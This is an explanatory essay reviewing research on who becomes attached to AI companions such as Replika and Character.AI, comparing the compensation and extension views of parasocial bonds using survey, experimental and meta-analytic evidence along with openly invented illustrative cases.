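# Who becomes attached to AI companions, and how studies can find out

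## What it means to be attached to an AI companion

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that people use for company, friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker markets it that way. Some products, such as Replika and Character.AI, offer a character the user can return to for months. Other people use a general assistant like ChatGPT in the same way. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reports 28 million active users for Character.AI, 2.5 million for Replika and more than 660 million for the chatbot XiaoIce. It also cites a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, in which 72% had tried an AI companion and 13% used one daily.

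Those figures measure use, though many people assume that the users are lonely. Researchers have debated a similar assumption since the 1950s, when it concerned people attached to television and radio hosts. Studies of AI companions have borrowed terms loosely from both that debate and the psychology of attachment.

Edith and Tomas are two invented users. Edith is 74, lives alone and can go four days speaking only to a shop assistant. Every evening she spends ten minutes with a chatbot, mostly talking about the crossword and tomorrow's weather, and when the service is down she puts the radio on. Tomas is 41, married and has many friends. For a year he has talked most nights with one character on a companion app. When an update changes how the character speaks, he sleeps badly, rereads old conversations and searches forums for a way to bring the old version back.

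Tomas, not Edith, shows the signs of attachment, and we can't tell from the sketches whether either of them is lonely. Many people would nevertheless say that Edith is both attached and lonely.

### Loneliness and isolation

Edith is socially isolated, meaning she has few relationships or little contact, however she feels about it. Loneliness is the unpleasant feeling that one's relationships fall short of what one wants. In *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness*, Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) distinguish this unwanted gap from chosen solitude, which can do people good. If Edith has about as much company as she wants, she is isolated but not lonely.

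Ciriello and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of loneliness by what is missing. Emotional loneliness is the lack of an attachment figure, someone to turn to. Social loneliness is the lack of a broad social network, and collective loneliness is the loss of connection to a shared identity, as a retired soldier might feel about the regiment. Tomas has plenty of friends, so he has little reason to be socially lonely, but he could still be emotionally lonely in his marriage. Similarly, a finding that attached users have partners and friends is evidence against their being isolated, but they may still be lonely.

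### The one-sided bond of 1956

The American researchers Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl noticed that broadcasters spoke to a mass audience and yet gave individual viewers a feeling of intimacy. Their 1956 article in the journal *Psychiatry* explained how. The host looks into the camera, wishes the audience good evening, and adjusts the performance to a response he can only suppose. The audience tends to supply that response. Horton and Wohl called the result a "simulacrum of conversational give and take", or para-social interaction, and described it as "one-sided, nondialectical, controlled by the performer, and not susceptible of mutual development". ("Nondialectical" means that neither side's next move answers the other's last one.)

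*Parasoziale Interaktion* (Hippel, 2003), a close reading of Horton and Wohl's article, identifies the lack of reciprocity as the decisive feature of parasocial interaction. Viewers feel less obligation to a performer than to a friend and can leave whenever they like, but Horton and Wohl treated this as a difference of degree. Viewers cannot change the relationship on offer or create a new one, because the performer never learns how they reacted.

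Later researchers distinguished parasocial interaction from parasocial relationships, which the original article had conflated. Parasocial interaction is the momentary sense of interacting with a media figure while watching or listening, as when a viewer says "good evening" back to the newsreader. A parasocial relationship is a lasting one-sided bond with a media figure or fictional character, such as one that leads a viewer to worry about a character between episodes. Groszman (2020) points out in *Revisiting parasocial theory in fan studies* that such a relationship can grow from observation alone, and that the person who has it may be fully aware that it is one-sided.

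Being attached is also different from being a fan. Researchers disagree about how fandom relates to parasocial relationships, according to Forster (2023) in *The Oxford Handbook of Parasocial Experiences*. Some hold that fans admire from a distance while a parasocial relationship feels like friendship, and others treat fandom as something that some parasocial relationships grow into. Several contributors to the handbook complain that studies in their areas set out to examine parasocial bonds but measure something related, such as liking or similarity.

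Horton and Wohl thought that, for most people, para-social bonds complement a normal social life and draw on the same skills as dealing with people face to face. But they also called the para-social "compensatory" for isolated people, to whom it offers "the elixir of sociability". They knew of extreme cases, such as *The Lonesome Gal*, a radio show in which Jean King talked seductively about her love life and wishes, and which drew marriage proposals from listeners. Even so, as Groszman stresses, they called a bond pathological only when it replaces all real social life or when the person holds to it in defiance of reality.

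### A partner that answers

Schramm, in *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships*, describes a broadcast as one-sided because the performer's action reaches the viewer but the viewer's reaction cannot reach the performer. A chatbot, by contrast, receives the user's messages and responds to them. Banks (2026), in *Ghosting the Machine*, goes through Horton and Wohl's criteria and concludes that "parasocial" is the wrong word for any human dealings with a conversational agent. Banks argues that each turn depends on the one before and that both parties shape the exchange. The messages are real, whereas a viewer has to imagine the other half of the conversation. Many systems also adapt to their users over time, and users put in effort of their own. Banks defines reciprocity minimally, as exchanges in which each side's contribution depends on the other's, whether or not both sides are human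 or have intentions.

Shu, Lai and He (2026), in *Human-AI attachment*, start from the same facts and define the bond as a special kind of parasocial attachment that is one-way and non-reciprocal, though with direct interaction. The disagreement is mostly about what reciprocity means. A newsreader can neither hear a particular viewer nor care about them, whereas a chatbot does take in what the user writes. Whether anything in the chatbot cares is a separate question, and Banks replies that nobody can settle it definitively about any other mind.

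Banks has the better case on the structure of the exchange. That case is weaker on mutual development, because a chatbot without memory between sessions does not develop along with its user. It is also weaker on control, because a company can rewrite a character overnight, as Tomas discovered, and that looks much like control by the performer. In Forster's handbook, the psychologist David Giles argues against classifying every case as either social or parasocial, since social situations can have parasocial elements and parasocial situations can have social ones.

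The term "parasocial relationship" is clearest when reserved for people's relationships with media figures and fictional characters. Researchers can then treat seventy years of findings about audiences as analogies to test on chatbot users. Because chatbots reply, an explanation that depends on the viewer getting no reply cannot apply to their users, but one that depends on wanting company might.

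### What makes a tie an attachment

Attachment theory began with the bond between infants and their caregivers. Its founder, John Bowlby, pictured attachment as a system that works something like a thermostat, as Khan and Blagrove (2026) explain in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads*. The system tracks how available a protective figure is. When danger, illness, fatigue or separation pushes a person's sense of security below a set point, the person seeks the figure out. Once security returns, the person is free to explore.

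An attachment bond is a tie to a particular figure who serves four functions. First, the person stays close to the figure. In an interview study of 14 Replika users that De Freitas cites, some kept the app open while they worked, and others made it part of their bedtime routine. Second, the person uses the figure as a safe haven, turning to it for comfort when distressed. Third, the figure is a secure base, which gives the person confidence to do other things. For example, someone might dare to have a hard conversation with a parent because the companion will be there afterwards. Fourth, the person suffers when separated from the figure.

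Many close ties lack some of this. Mary Ainsworth, who developed the theory alongside Bowlby, used the wider term "affectional bond" for a lasting, emotionally important tie to one irreplaceable figure, with a wish for contact and distress at unwanted separation. The bond is an attachment only if the person also draws security from the figure. De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four functions of attachment, though the evidence for the secure base is the most tentative. Khan and Blagrove find that robot studies often make stronger claims about attachment than their designs can support.

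Time spent with a companion is a poor guide to attachment. Khan and Blagrove cite early work in which infants did not reliably choose the adult who fed and washed them most as their special figure. Edith talks to her chatbot every day but readily replaces it with a radio, so she fails the test of having an irreplaceable figure. Tomas passes that test and also grieves. Whether he is attached in Ainsworth's strict sense depends on details missing from the sketch, such as where he goes when he is frightened.

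Attachment style is a person's usual way of handling closeness, not a bond with a particular partner. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026) describes the common way of measuring it in adults, with one score for anxiety and one for avoidance. Anxious people tend to fear losing the other person, avoidant people keep their distance, and those low on both count as secure. Tomas could have an anxious style and no bond with any chatbot, or a secure style and a strong bond with one.

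### Liking, dependence and problematic use

Edith likes her chatbot, but liking is a favourable opinion and can change independently of attachment. In a survey that De Freitas describes, Replika users expected to be not noticeably more disappointed at losing their companion than at losing other favourite products, but they expected to mourn it more than any other technology. Only a beloved pet ranked higher. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found a similar split over a month of conversations: users' sadness at the end of their sessions rose by about 1.9 percentage points a week while the quality of the relationship declined. Sadness at parting is only one of the four functions of attachment, so this is evidence about only part of it.

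Edith and Tomas both treat the chatbot as a social partner, which is called companionship use. This can happen with or without a bond. Dependence means having trouble managing without the system, whether or not the reason is social. A programmer who can no longer work without an AI assistant may switch to a rival product without regret. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* separates dependence on what AI can do from difficulty adapting when a particular relationship changes.

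Problematic use is use that disrupts a person's life or continues despite the distress it causes. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) lists anxiety, guilt and continued engagement despite distress among the harms that researchers have documented in companion users. A strong bond does not prove that a person's use is problematic. The closest large body of data is on social media influencers. In *Parasocial Engagement With Social Media Influencers and Mental Health Outcomes*, Li, Liu and Liu (2026) pooled 17 studies and found that stronger parasocial engagement correlated with both good outcomes (0.38, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and bad ones (0.24).

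### Starting, becoming attached and coming to harm

Studies of AI companions often merge three questions: who starts using them, who becomes attached, and who comes to harm. The answers can point in different directions. Suppose a town of 1,000 adults, 200 of them lonely, with these invented figures:

| | 200 lonely adults | 800 other adults |
|---|---|---|
| Start using a companion | 100 (50%) | 200 (25%) |
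| Become attached | 10 (10% of those who start) | 40 (20% of those who start) |
| Come to harm | 6 (60% of the attached) | 4 (10% of the attached) |

In a hypothetical town, lonely people are twice as likely as others to start using an AI companion, half as likely to become attached once they have started, and six times as likely to come to harm once attached. Three researchers study the town. The first surveys all the residents and finds that 5% of both lonely people and others are attached, so loneliness seems irrelevant to attachment. The second surveys only users and finds that 20% of attached users are lonely, compared with 36% of other users. The third works in a clinic and finds that six of the ten people who came to harm are lonely, compared with one in five adults in the town. All three report their figures correctly. They would contradict one another only if each described the result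 as a finding about "who is drawn to AI companions".

Real cases do not always fit the table. Some people start using an AI companion for reasons other than company, and some start because a researcher asked them to. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* warns that participants given a paid subscription may become attached and then grieve when the study ends. Harm can also occur without attachment, for instance when someone in crisis gets a bad answer in a first conversation. Calling an outcome a harm of the chatbot means comparing it with how the person would have fared without the chatbot. The same comparison is part of the idea of a susceptible user, someone in whom using an AI companion would cause attachment or harm that it would not cause in most other people.

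### Four views of who becomes attached

On the compensation view, people form bonds with AI companions to make up for missing human contact. If this is right, lonelier people will form stronger bonds, and those bonds will weaken when they have satisfying human company again.

According to the extension view, bonds with AI companions come from the same sociability that produces human friendships. If this is right, loneliness should have little to do with attachment, or attached users might even be less lonely than others.

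According to the disposition view, lasting traits such as attachment style or a readiness to see minds in machines determine who becomes attached to an AI companion. If so, loneliness should correlate with attachment only in people with certain traits.

The exposure view holds that repeated use and product design create bonds, including in people who weren't seeking them. If so, the amount of use and the product's design should predict attachment better than how lonely someone was at the start. Any loneliness among attached users may have developed after they began using the product.

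## The view that attachment makes up for missing human contact

The compensation view applies to AI companions an older idea about audiences, which media researchers call the parasocial compensation hypothesis. The argument has four steps:

1. People need to belong, which means having relationships in which they feel cared for.
2. When that need goes unmet, they look for a substitute.
3. A figure that responds to them, or seems to, satisfies part of the need.
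4. The people whose need is least satisfied therefore form the strongest bonds.

Few psychologists would dispute that people need to belong, but this doesn't favour the compensation view over its rivals, because a need that everyone has could just as well lead sociable people to form bonds of every kind. Researchers have run experiments on whether people look for substitutes for human contact and whether those substitutes bring relief. But the evidence for the claim that lonely people bond most, which is what people usually mean when they say that AI companions attract the lonely, comes almost entirely from surveys.

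### Looking for a substitute

In *Social surrogacy* (2009), Derrick, Gabriel and Hugenberg proposed that the characters in a favourite television programme can stand in for real company. The University at Buffalo's *A Warm TV Can Drive Away Feelings of Loneliness and Rejection* (2009), a press release on the research, describes their four studies. In the first, 701 undergraduates reported turning to favourite programmes when they felt lonely and feeling less lonely while watching. In the next, an experiment with 102 students, those who had just written an essay that aroused their need to belong then wrote for longer about a favourite programme than about one they cared less for. This suggests that an unmet need can make a favourite more absorbing, but writing about a programme for longer does not show that someone would choose television over phoning a friend.

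The lockdowns of 2020 reduced face-to-face contact for people who had not chosen to be isolated. Bradley Bond, a communication researcher at the University of San Diego, surveyed 166 Americans four times between 7 April and 7 June 2020, as Dolan (2021) reports in *Longitudinal study shows how parasocial relationships changed over time*. Each participant named four close friends and four celebrities or fictional characters who felt almost like friends, then rated how close they felt to each. Closeness to friends held steady, contrary to Bond's prediction. Closeness to the media figures grew, and it tended to grow more in people whose face-to-face contact had fallen further.

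That last finding is what one would expect if people were compensating, and it is better evidence than a survey of people who happen to be isolated. But the study had no comparison group living normally, and people stuck at home may have grown closer to characters simply by seeing more of them. Bond suspects another cause, that people may start to process friends and media figures in similar ways when they see their friends mainly on screens. The bonds also grew most in people low in attachment anxiety, who are not the people one would most expect to crave closeness. And because the panel ended in June 2020, there are no data on whether the bonds weakened once people saw their friends as usual, as they should have if people were compensating.

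Bond's participants lost contact with people they still felt close to. Other research suggests that contact itself can be the problem. In *When Do Real-World Rejections Motivate People to Seek Out Symbolic Social Bonds* (2025), Murray and six colleagues pooled daily diaries from 2,794 people in the United States and Britain, written during the first six months of the pandemic. Each day the participants rated how hurt or rejected they felt by people they knew, and recorded their time with friends, family and partners and with their favourite shows, books and celebrities.

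Feeling more hurt than usual predicted more time with these favourites the next day, but only if the person had also spent more time than usual with close others. After a day with less company than usual, hurt made no detectable difference. Murray's team's explanation is that people who can avoid a hurtful relative for a day do so, while people who live with that relative turn to a character who can't reject them.

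A second study, of 691 undergraduates just before the pandemic, gave a similar result. Among students who had recently seen a lot of the people close to them, those who felt disconnected spent more time with favourite shows and celebrities. Among students who had seen less of the people close to them, the relationship was slightly negative but not statistically significant. On a simple version of the compensation view, students who felt disconnected and also had little company should have been the most drawn to these shows and celebrities.

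The diary effects are tiny. Even after a day with plenty of company, going from no hurt to the maximum predicted a rise of only about 0.06 in time spent, on a scale from 0 to 4. The researchers also checked whether hurt and company together predicted more time with the news, which would have suggested that people wanted distraction. They found no significant effect, but the estimate for news (0.013) is so close to the one for favourites (0.019) that the check is weak evidence either way.

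A defender can reply that attachment makes up for a lack of acceptance rather than a lack of time with people. De Freitas cites research in which people were more likely to form unusual attachments, for instance to objects, when those close to them failed to provide security. This seems to me the right way to repair the view, and it changes whom we should expect to become attached. If Tomas's wife has become cold or critical, he may be more likely than Edith to become attached to an AI companion.

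### Relief from a one-sided bond

The remaining two studies in *Social surrogacy* tested whether a substitute helps. One threatened 116 students' sense of security in a close relationship. Thinking about a favourite programme protected them against the usual fall in mood and self-esteem, but the protection against feeling rejected was only a trend. In the other, 222 people wrote about a favourite programme, a programme they watched when nothing else was on, or an academic success. Words about rejection came to mind less readily for those who had written about a favourite. *Social surrogacy* calls this evidence "preliminary" and leaves open whether such programmes satisfy the need to belong or merely suppress it. The difference matters for the compensation view because a suppressed need would remain unmet.

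People believe that one-sided bonds help them. Another team recruited 1,688 viewers through ten YouTube creators and asked how well different people met their emotional needs, such as cheering them up when they were sad. The viewers rated a creator they felt they knew well as better at this than an acquaintance they knew in person, but worse than someone they were close to. A further 501 British and American adults gave the same ranking, including those who thought of a celebrity or fictional character instead of a YouTuber.

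The same team then tested whether rejection makes people rely on such a bond. They randomly assigned 896 viewers to write about a time when someone close had either hurt or supported them, then asked everyone to rate how responsive their favourite creator was to their needs. The team had expected higher ratings from viewers who wrote about being hurt, but found no difference on average. Writing about being hurt did raise ratings among viewers with high self-esteem, but not among those with low self-esteem, who might be expected to need a substitute more. It did not make either group feel closer to the creator.

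The researchers suggest that people with low self-esteem may rely on these bonds all the time, so a new rejection has no further effect. Consistent with that, among viewers who had written about being supported, those with lower self-esteem gave higher ratings. This explanation could be true, but it makes compensation hard to test, because either a rise after rejection or no rise would count as compensation.

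Believing that a bond is useful is also different from getting relief from it. Stein, Liebers and Faiss (2022), in *Feeling Better…but Also Less Lonely?*, measured relief directly. They randomly assigned 151 German-speaking adults to write about a favourite media character, write about a beloved friend or relative, or solve puzzles. The writing tasks lasted at least four minutes. Participants rated their current mood and loneliness on five-point scales before and after the task.

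| Average change after the task | Media character | Friend or relative | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative mood | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.07 |
| Momentary loneliness | −0.03 | −0.24 | −0.04 |

Thinking about a character improved mood about as much as thinking about a loved one did, but it reduced loneliness no more than naming capital cities and doing sums. Stein and colleagues found no sign that lonelier participants gained more from thinking about a character.

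The researchers offer several replies in defense of the compensation view. Most participants were not very lonely to begin with, so there was little loneliness to reduce. Participants also only thought about the character, without watching or reading anything, and perhaps thinking about someone reduces loneliness only when the relationship is real. Finally, the researchers argue that cheering people up is part of what company does, so a character who cheers someone up replaces part of what company provides, even if the person feels as lonely as before.

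The point about the sample is good, but the participants who wrote about a loved one came from the same pool, and their loneliness did fall. The argument about mood is weaker, because many things, such as a hot bath, can improve people's mood without making up for missing friends.

### Relief from a partner that replies

The compensation view is more promising for AI companions than for television, because a chatbot replies. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, began with an interview with Replika's chief executive and her investors, who all said that people used the app because they were lonely and that it helped. To check the first claim, the team trained language models to detect mentions of loneliness in conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot launched in 2008, and in reviews of companion apps. Such mentions suggest that some users want relief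 from loneliness, but they can't show how common that motive is. Many lonely people never say they are lonely, and an app that helps lonely people will attract reviews about loneliness.

The experiments on the second half of this view are much stronger. The team assigned participants to spend 15 minutes talking to an AI companion, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing, and measured their loneliness before and after. To Vima's *Can AI make us less lonely?*, an account by one of the researchers, reports that loneliness fell by about 20 percentage points after talking to the companion and 19 after talking to a person. It didn't fall in the other two groups. A later experiment ran for a week. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), the version published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, describes the result as "momentary reductions" after each use.

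To find out why the conversations worked, the team compared a caring companion with an AI assistant that showed no empathy and with a simple chatbot that could do only a few tasks. About 1,500 people took part. Some of the relief came from how competently the chatbot handled the conversation, but more came from feeling heard, the sense that someone has understood what you said and taken it in with attention and respect. The published version also reports that neither distraction nor confiding was enough to explain the effect.

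This is good evidence that a responsive figure can relieve loneliness for a while, but it also raises a problem for the idea that lonely people go looking for chatbots. Participants expected less relief than they got, and De Freitas and colleagues worry that people who underestimate AI companions may never try them. If so, many lonely people have no reason to seek one out. A single try, perhaps out of curiosity or boredom, might be enough to correct their expectations, but then they would start looking for a substitute only after the first conversation, which something other than loneliness may have prompted.

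De Freitas also notes that participants got similar relief each time but did not become steadily less lonely over the week. In another experiment he describes, texting daily with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, though the peers had met briefly in person beforehand. Neither result refutes the compensation view, because a chatbot can substitute for human contact without being as good. Relief that wears off may even support the view, since someone who is still lonely the next evening has a reason to return to the chatbot.

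### Lonely users of Replika

The best-known survey in favour of the view is *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, by Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024). In late 2021 they emailed randomly chosen Replika users and offered a $20 gift card for completing a long questionnaire. All 1,006 respondents were adult students who had used the app for more than a month. On a standard loneliness scale, 90% of them counted as lonely, including 43% who counted as severely or very severely lonely.

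Maples and colleagues compared the 90% with a figure of 53% for American college students from a separate national survey. They did not survey a matching group of students who had never used Replika, and about a quarter of their respondents lived outside the United States. Their sample also excluded anyone who had quit the app within a month. De Freitas and colleagues regard such selection effects as the overwhelming problem with surveys of existing users. Maples and colleagues say it is unclear whether loneliness first drew these students to Replika.

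Defenders can reply that the gap between 90% and 53% is large, and that the two surveys would have to differ severely to explain all of it. I find that fairly persuasive, at least as a reason to think that student users of Replika in 2021 were lonelier than other students. Studies of other AI users have also linked small social networks to using Character.AI for companionship, and lower social connection to later chatbot use.

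In the same survey, 90% of respondents also reported medium to high social support, meaning they thought they had people to turn to, but people quote this figure less often. If 90% were lonely and 90% had at least medium support, then both were true of at least 80%. Most of these students did not lack people, so if they were making up for something, it was probably a lack of closeness or understanding. Alternatively, some may have counted Replika itself as support, and Maples and colleagues suggest that using it may have made some students feel better supported.

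The survey did not measure attachment, so it offers little evidence on whether the loneliest users bond most. The closest evidence comes from 30 students who said, without being asked, that Replika had kept them from attempting suicide. They reported more kinds of benefit than the other respondents and were more inclined to see Replika as human-like. They were also more often depressed (23% against 6%), but no more likely to be lonely. However, 90% of the whole sample was lonely, so this group's rate could not have been much higher.

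Surveys of media audiences have a related problem. *Adaptation of Parasocial Relationships in Social Media Scale* reports that life satisfaction statistically connects loneliness with parasocial relationships, and interprets this as compensation by people whose offline lives disappoint them. But that connection doesn't show whether the disappointment came before the bond.

### From relief to attachment

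Even if lonely people do look for substitutes and talking to a chatbot relieves them, it doesn't follow that loneliness determines who becomes attached. Feeling less lonely after talking to a chatbot doesn't show why someone started using it or whether they will keep using it. De Freitas and colleagues assigned people to chatbots, so their participants had not come looking for company, and they felt less lonely anyway. People who never sought out a chatbot can therefore also have a reason to return to it.

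Defenders answer that relief works as a reward. Someone who feels lonely every evening gets that reward every evening, while a contented person has little to gain, so over several months the lonely person would build the stronger bond. This is plausible, but it requires lonelier people to gain more from each conversation or to talk more often, and the gain must turn into a tie to one particular companion. Edith may well feel better after talking to her chatbot, though she isn't attached to it. An experiment that measures loneliness before and after a conversation can't distinguish her from Tomas.

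The experiments also arouse or relieve a feeling that lasts for minutes, whereas the claim that AI companions attract the lonely is about people who are lonely most of the time. Stein and colleagues use the same distinction to defend the compensation view. They argue that earlier researchers missed compensation by asking about loneliness in general, since a television show might help someone through one lonely evening without changing their view of their social life. They cite a meta-analysis in which parasocial bonds were related to immediate social needs but not to general loneliness. They also point out that in Bond's research, people who kept strictly to social distancing had especially intense parasocial experiences, whether or not they had reported a lack of real-life ties.

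The claim that people turn to substitutes when they need company can still hold if that need is temporary. Temporary loneliness can explain why someone opens an app on a particular evening, but it is much less useful for explaining why one user becomes attached and another doesn't, because almost everyone feels lonely at times. To explain that difference, people who feel lonely more often would need to form stronger attachments, and those people should also score as lonelier in general.

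The diaries that Murray and colleagues collected allow a rough comparison of this sort, using hurt instead of loneliness and time instead of attachment. People who felt more hurt on average spent more time with their favourite shows, books and celebrities (a correlation of 0.25), but they also spent more time on the news (0.19). Hardly anyone follows the news for the newsreader's company, so much of the first correlation may reflect hurt people spending more time with media of any kind.

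## The view that attachment grows from ordinary sociability

People can spend more time with shows and celebrities without becoming attached to any of them. On the extension view, attachment develops much as an acquaintance becomes a friend. A person likes someone, finds things in common with them, learns about their life and starts to wonder how they are getting on. People who do this readily with neighbours and colleagues will also do it with a newsreader, a character in a serial or a chatbot. Tomas, who has many friends, may have become attached to his companion because he makes friends easily, not because his marriage lacks something.

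Horton and Wohl already thought that most para-social bonds draw on everyday social skills. The Panksepp-Jakobson hypothesis, which Nathan Walter, Emily Andrews and Forster explain in Forster's handbook, is a more recent version of this idea. It holds that people process one-sided relationships with the same neural circuits as mutual ones. Human brains evolved long before there were screens, so a familiar, friendly face on television prompts some of the same responses as one seen in person, even though viewers know that the character is not their friend.

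If attachment grows from ordinary sociability, people should bond most with figures who would make good friends. People who make friends easily should also bond at least as strongly as people who don't.

The claim about figures has plenty of support. Viewers form stronger bonds with people on screen who resemble them and whom they find attractive or likeable. Followers also feel closer to celebrities who disclose more about themselves on social media, just as people who confide in each other tend to become closer. But these findings only concern which figures viewers choose, and the compensation view is consistent with them too, since somebody with no friends would presumably also choose a substitute who seemed like a good friend. The two views differ on which viewers become attached, and researchers have mostly tested this by asking whether lonely people form stronger bonds.

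### Lonely viewers and the evening news

Several studies in the 1970s looked for stronger bonds among people with few opportunities for company, but often found only weak relationships between the two. In *Loneliness, Parasocial Interaction, and Local Television News Viewing*, Rubin, Perse and Powell (1985) thought this was because earlier researchers had counted the alternatives to television available to a viewer, which comes closer to measuring isolation than loneliness. Rubin and his co-authors instead asked people how lonely they felt.

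They gave 329 people questionnaires that measured loneliness and how far people relied on television when lonely, compared with alternatives such as seeing friends or reading a book. They also measured people's bond with a favourite local newsreader, which they called parasocial interaction, using statements such as "I like hearing the voice of my favorite newscaster in my home". They expected a need for company, arising from loneliness, to predict this bond.

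Lonelier people talked less with others and relied slightly more on television when lonely (a correlation of 0.18). People with a stronger bond to a newsreader also relied slightly more on television when lonely (0.15). But loneliness did not correlate with the strength of the bond.

These results are compatible. If loneliness were linked to the bond only through reliance on television, the expected correlation between the two would be 0.18 × 0.15, or about 0.03, which is far too small for a survey of 329 people to detect. Lonely people may well turn on the television for company, much as Edith uses her radio, without feeling any closer to the newsreader than other viewers do.

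Viewers who felt close to a newsreader tended to like the news, find it true to life and watch it for information. A supporter of the extension view can compare this to making friends through a shared interest. I think that comparison reads a lot into the finding, since people who like the news will tend to like its presenters.

Perse and Rubin (1990), in *Chronic loneliness and television use*, went on to study people whose loneliness persists. Ashe and McCutcheon (2001), in *Shyness, Loneliness, and Attitude Toward Celebrities*, report that the lonely people in that study watched a lot of television and films, but mainly to pass the time, not to form or deepen attachments. Vogel, in *Loneliness and depression and their relation to parasocial interaction*, gave 226 college students a parasocial scale that Rubin and others had used, and found virtually no relationship between their scores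 and loneliness. Depression was related to the scores at a statistically significant level, but Vogel considered the relationship too weak to be meaningful.

The idea that lonely people bond more persisted despite these results. Stein and colleagues cite Tsao (1996) among the researchers who proposed that lonely people turn to media characters for companionship.

### A second look at celebrities

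Ashe and McCutcheon suspected that the 1985 survey had missed a real effect. Its participants had to choose from a few local newsreaders, and some may not have cared about any of them. So Ashe and McCutcheon let 150 people in Orlando, most of them community college students, name a favourite celebrity from any field. They used a newer version of the loneliness questionnaire and added a measure of shyness.

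Participants also completed the Celebrity Attitude Scale, which has three parts. The social part covers enjoying a celebrity with friends. The intense part covers strong personal feelings, such as being obsessed with details of the celebrity's life. The mildly pathological part includes being willing to do something illegal if the celebrity asked. Ashe and McCutcheon expected the strongest correlations among people whose favourite was an actor or talk show host, because actors and hosts are on screen so often.

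| Correlation with | Shyness, all 150 | Loneliness, all 150 | Shyness, 75 fans of actors and hosts | Loneliness, 75 fans of actors and hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Social part | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Intense part | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Mildly pathological part | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

Fifteen of the sixteen correlations are positive, as Ashe and McCutcheon predicted, but all are weak. The largest, 0.24, accounts for only about 6% of the variation in scores. It is the only one that reached statistical significance, and sixteen tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one significant result by chance. General interest in celebrities predicted the total score much better, with a correlation of 0.40.

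The scale may favour sociable people, because more than half of the average total came from the social part and lonely people may have fewer friends with whom to discuss a celebrity. But this can't explain the lack of a relationship between loneliness and scores on the scale, because loneliness was no better at predicting intense personal feelings, which don't require friends. Ashe and McCutcheon had expected loneliness to correlate most strongly with those feelings, but the correlation in the whole sample was −0.02.

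The highest figures are in the bottom row. Loneliness may matter for a small number of extreme fans, as Ashe and McCutcheon allow, but their data are too weak to show it. A survey of ordinary students would include few such people.

According to one theory, people with lasting social deficits seek out "safe" bonds. In *Parasocial relationships and self discrepancies* (2008), Derrick, Gabriel and Tippin described this theory as intuitively appealing but said it lacked consistent empirical support. Derrick and Gabriel also worked on the experiments on favourite television programmes, so they were not hostile to the idea that such bonds can stand in for company.

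### Four decades of studies together

Tukachinsky, Walter and Saucier (2020), in *Antecedents and Effects of Parasocial Relationships*, pooled four decades of research (k = 120, where k is the number of results or studies pooled). They found that the strength of parasocial relationships was not significantly related to "social deficiencies" but correlated strongly with seeing oneself as similar to the figure, identifying with the figure and being absorbed in the story. They interpret this as support for the view that parasocial relationships extend social life instead of replacing it.

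This is probably the best evidence for the extension view, but it is narrower than it looks. In a chapter of Forster's handbook on parasocial relationships and social life, Dara Greenwood and Alice Aldoukhov report that the result for loneliness comes from 11 studies. Much of the rest of the research was about other questions, such as whether bonds make people easier to persuade.

"Social deficiencies" could also mean several things. Greenwood and Aldoukhov take the result to be about loneliness. Stein and colleagues cite the same meta-analysis for their distinction between general loneliness and immediate social needs, and they read its null result as applying only to general loneliness.

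Failing to find a relationship is also different from showing that there isn't one. A pooled correlation comes with a confidence interval, which is roughly the range of values that fit the data. Suppose a meta-analysis estimates the correlation between loneliness and attachment at 0.02, and the result isn't statistically significant. If the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.07, loneliness hardly matters on average. But if it runs from −0.20 to 0.24, loneliness could have a noticeable effect in either direction.

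Those numbers are invented, but the meta-analysis of social media influencers by Li and colleagues contains a real example. The pooled correlation between parasocial engagement and psychological distress was 0.17, which was not significant. Its interval ran from −0.11 to 0.43, so the result does not show that such bonds are unrelated to distress.

### How an average can hide opposite effects

Even a precisely estimated average effect of zero could hide real effects. If loneliness strengthened bonds in half the population and weakened them equally in the other half, a study of everyone would find no average effect.

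Something like this may have happened in a 2008 study of students by Wang and colleagues, which Greenwood and Aldoukhov describe in Forster's handbook. Overall, long-lasting loneliness was not significantly related to how strongly students bonded with a favourite television character. However, lonelier women had weaker bonds, while lonelier men had stronger ones.

In a survey of Chinese students by Mu Hu and colleagues, men who were romantically lonelier reported weaker romantic feelings for media figures, but there was no such relationship among women. The result for men fits the extension view better than finding no relationship would, because the same interest in romance could lead a man both to a partner and to a crush on an actress. But the researchers did not report who was single, and their measure of romantic loneliness did not distinguish unhappy single people from people unhappy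 with their partners.

Other evidence on romance suggests that attachment compensates for unmet needs. Nicole Liebers found that single cinema-goers were more attracted to an actor, both emotionally and physically, than those in relationships were. Forster found that some teenagers kept their celebrity crushes after they had started dating, and suggests that the crush met a need that the boyfriend or girlfriend did not. On that interpretation, the teenagers were compensating even though they had partners, although the finding alone looks like an extension of ordinary romance.

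An effect confined to a minority can also disappear in an average. In a survey of adolescents by Bradley Bond, loneliness went with stronger parasocial relationships among lesbian, gay and bisexual teenagers but not among heterosexual ones. Bond suggests that the lesbian, gay and bisexual teenagers were making up for a lack of support in their lives. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 in a group that makes up a tenth of the sample and zero among everyone else, and the groups are otherwise alike. The correlation in the whole sample would be about 0.03. A researcher would probably report that loneliness doesn't matter, which would be wrong for a tenth of the sample.

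Loneliness could even have opposite effects on the same person. Lonely people have more reason to want a bond, but Ashe and McCutcheon note that they also tend to have weaker communication skills. If forming a parasocial relationship takes some of the same skills as forming a friendship, loneliness could also make people less able to form the bond they want. The compensation view would then be right about their motive, even though forming a bond requires social skills, as the extension view holds.

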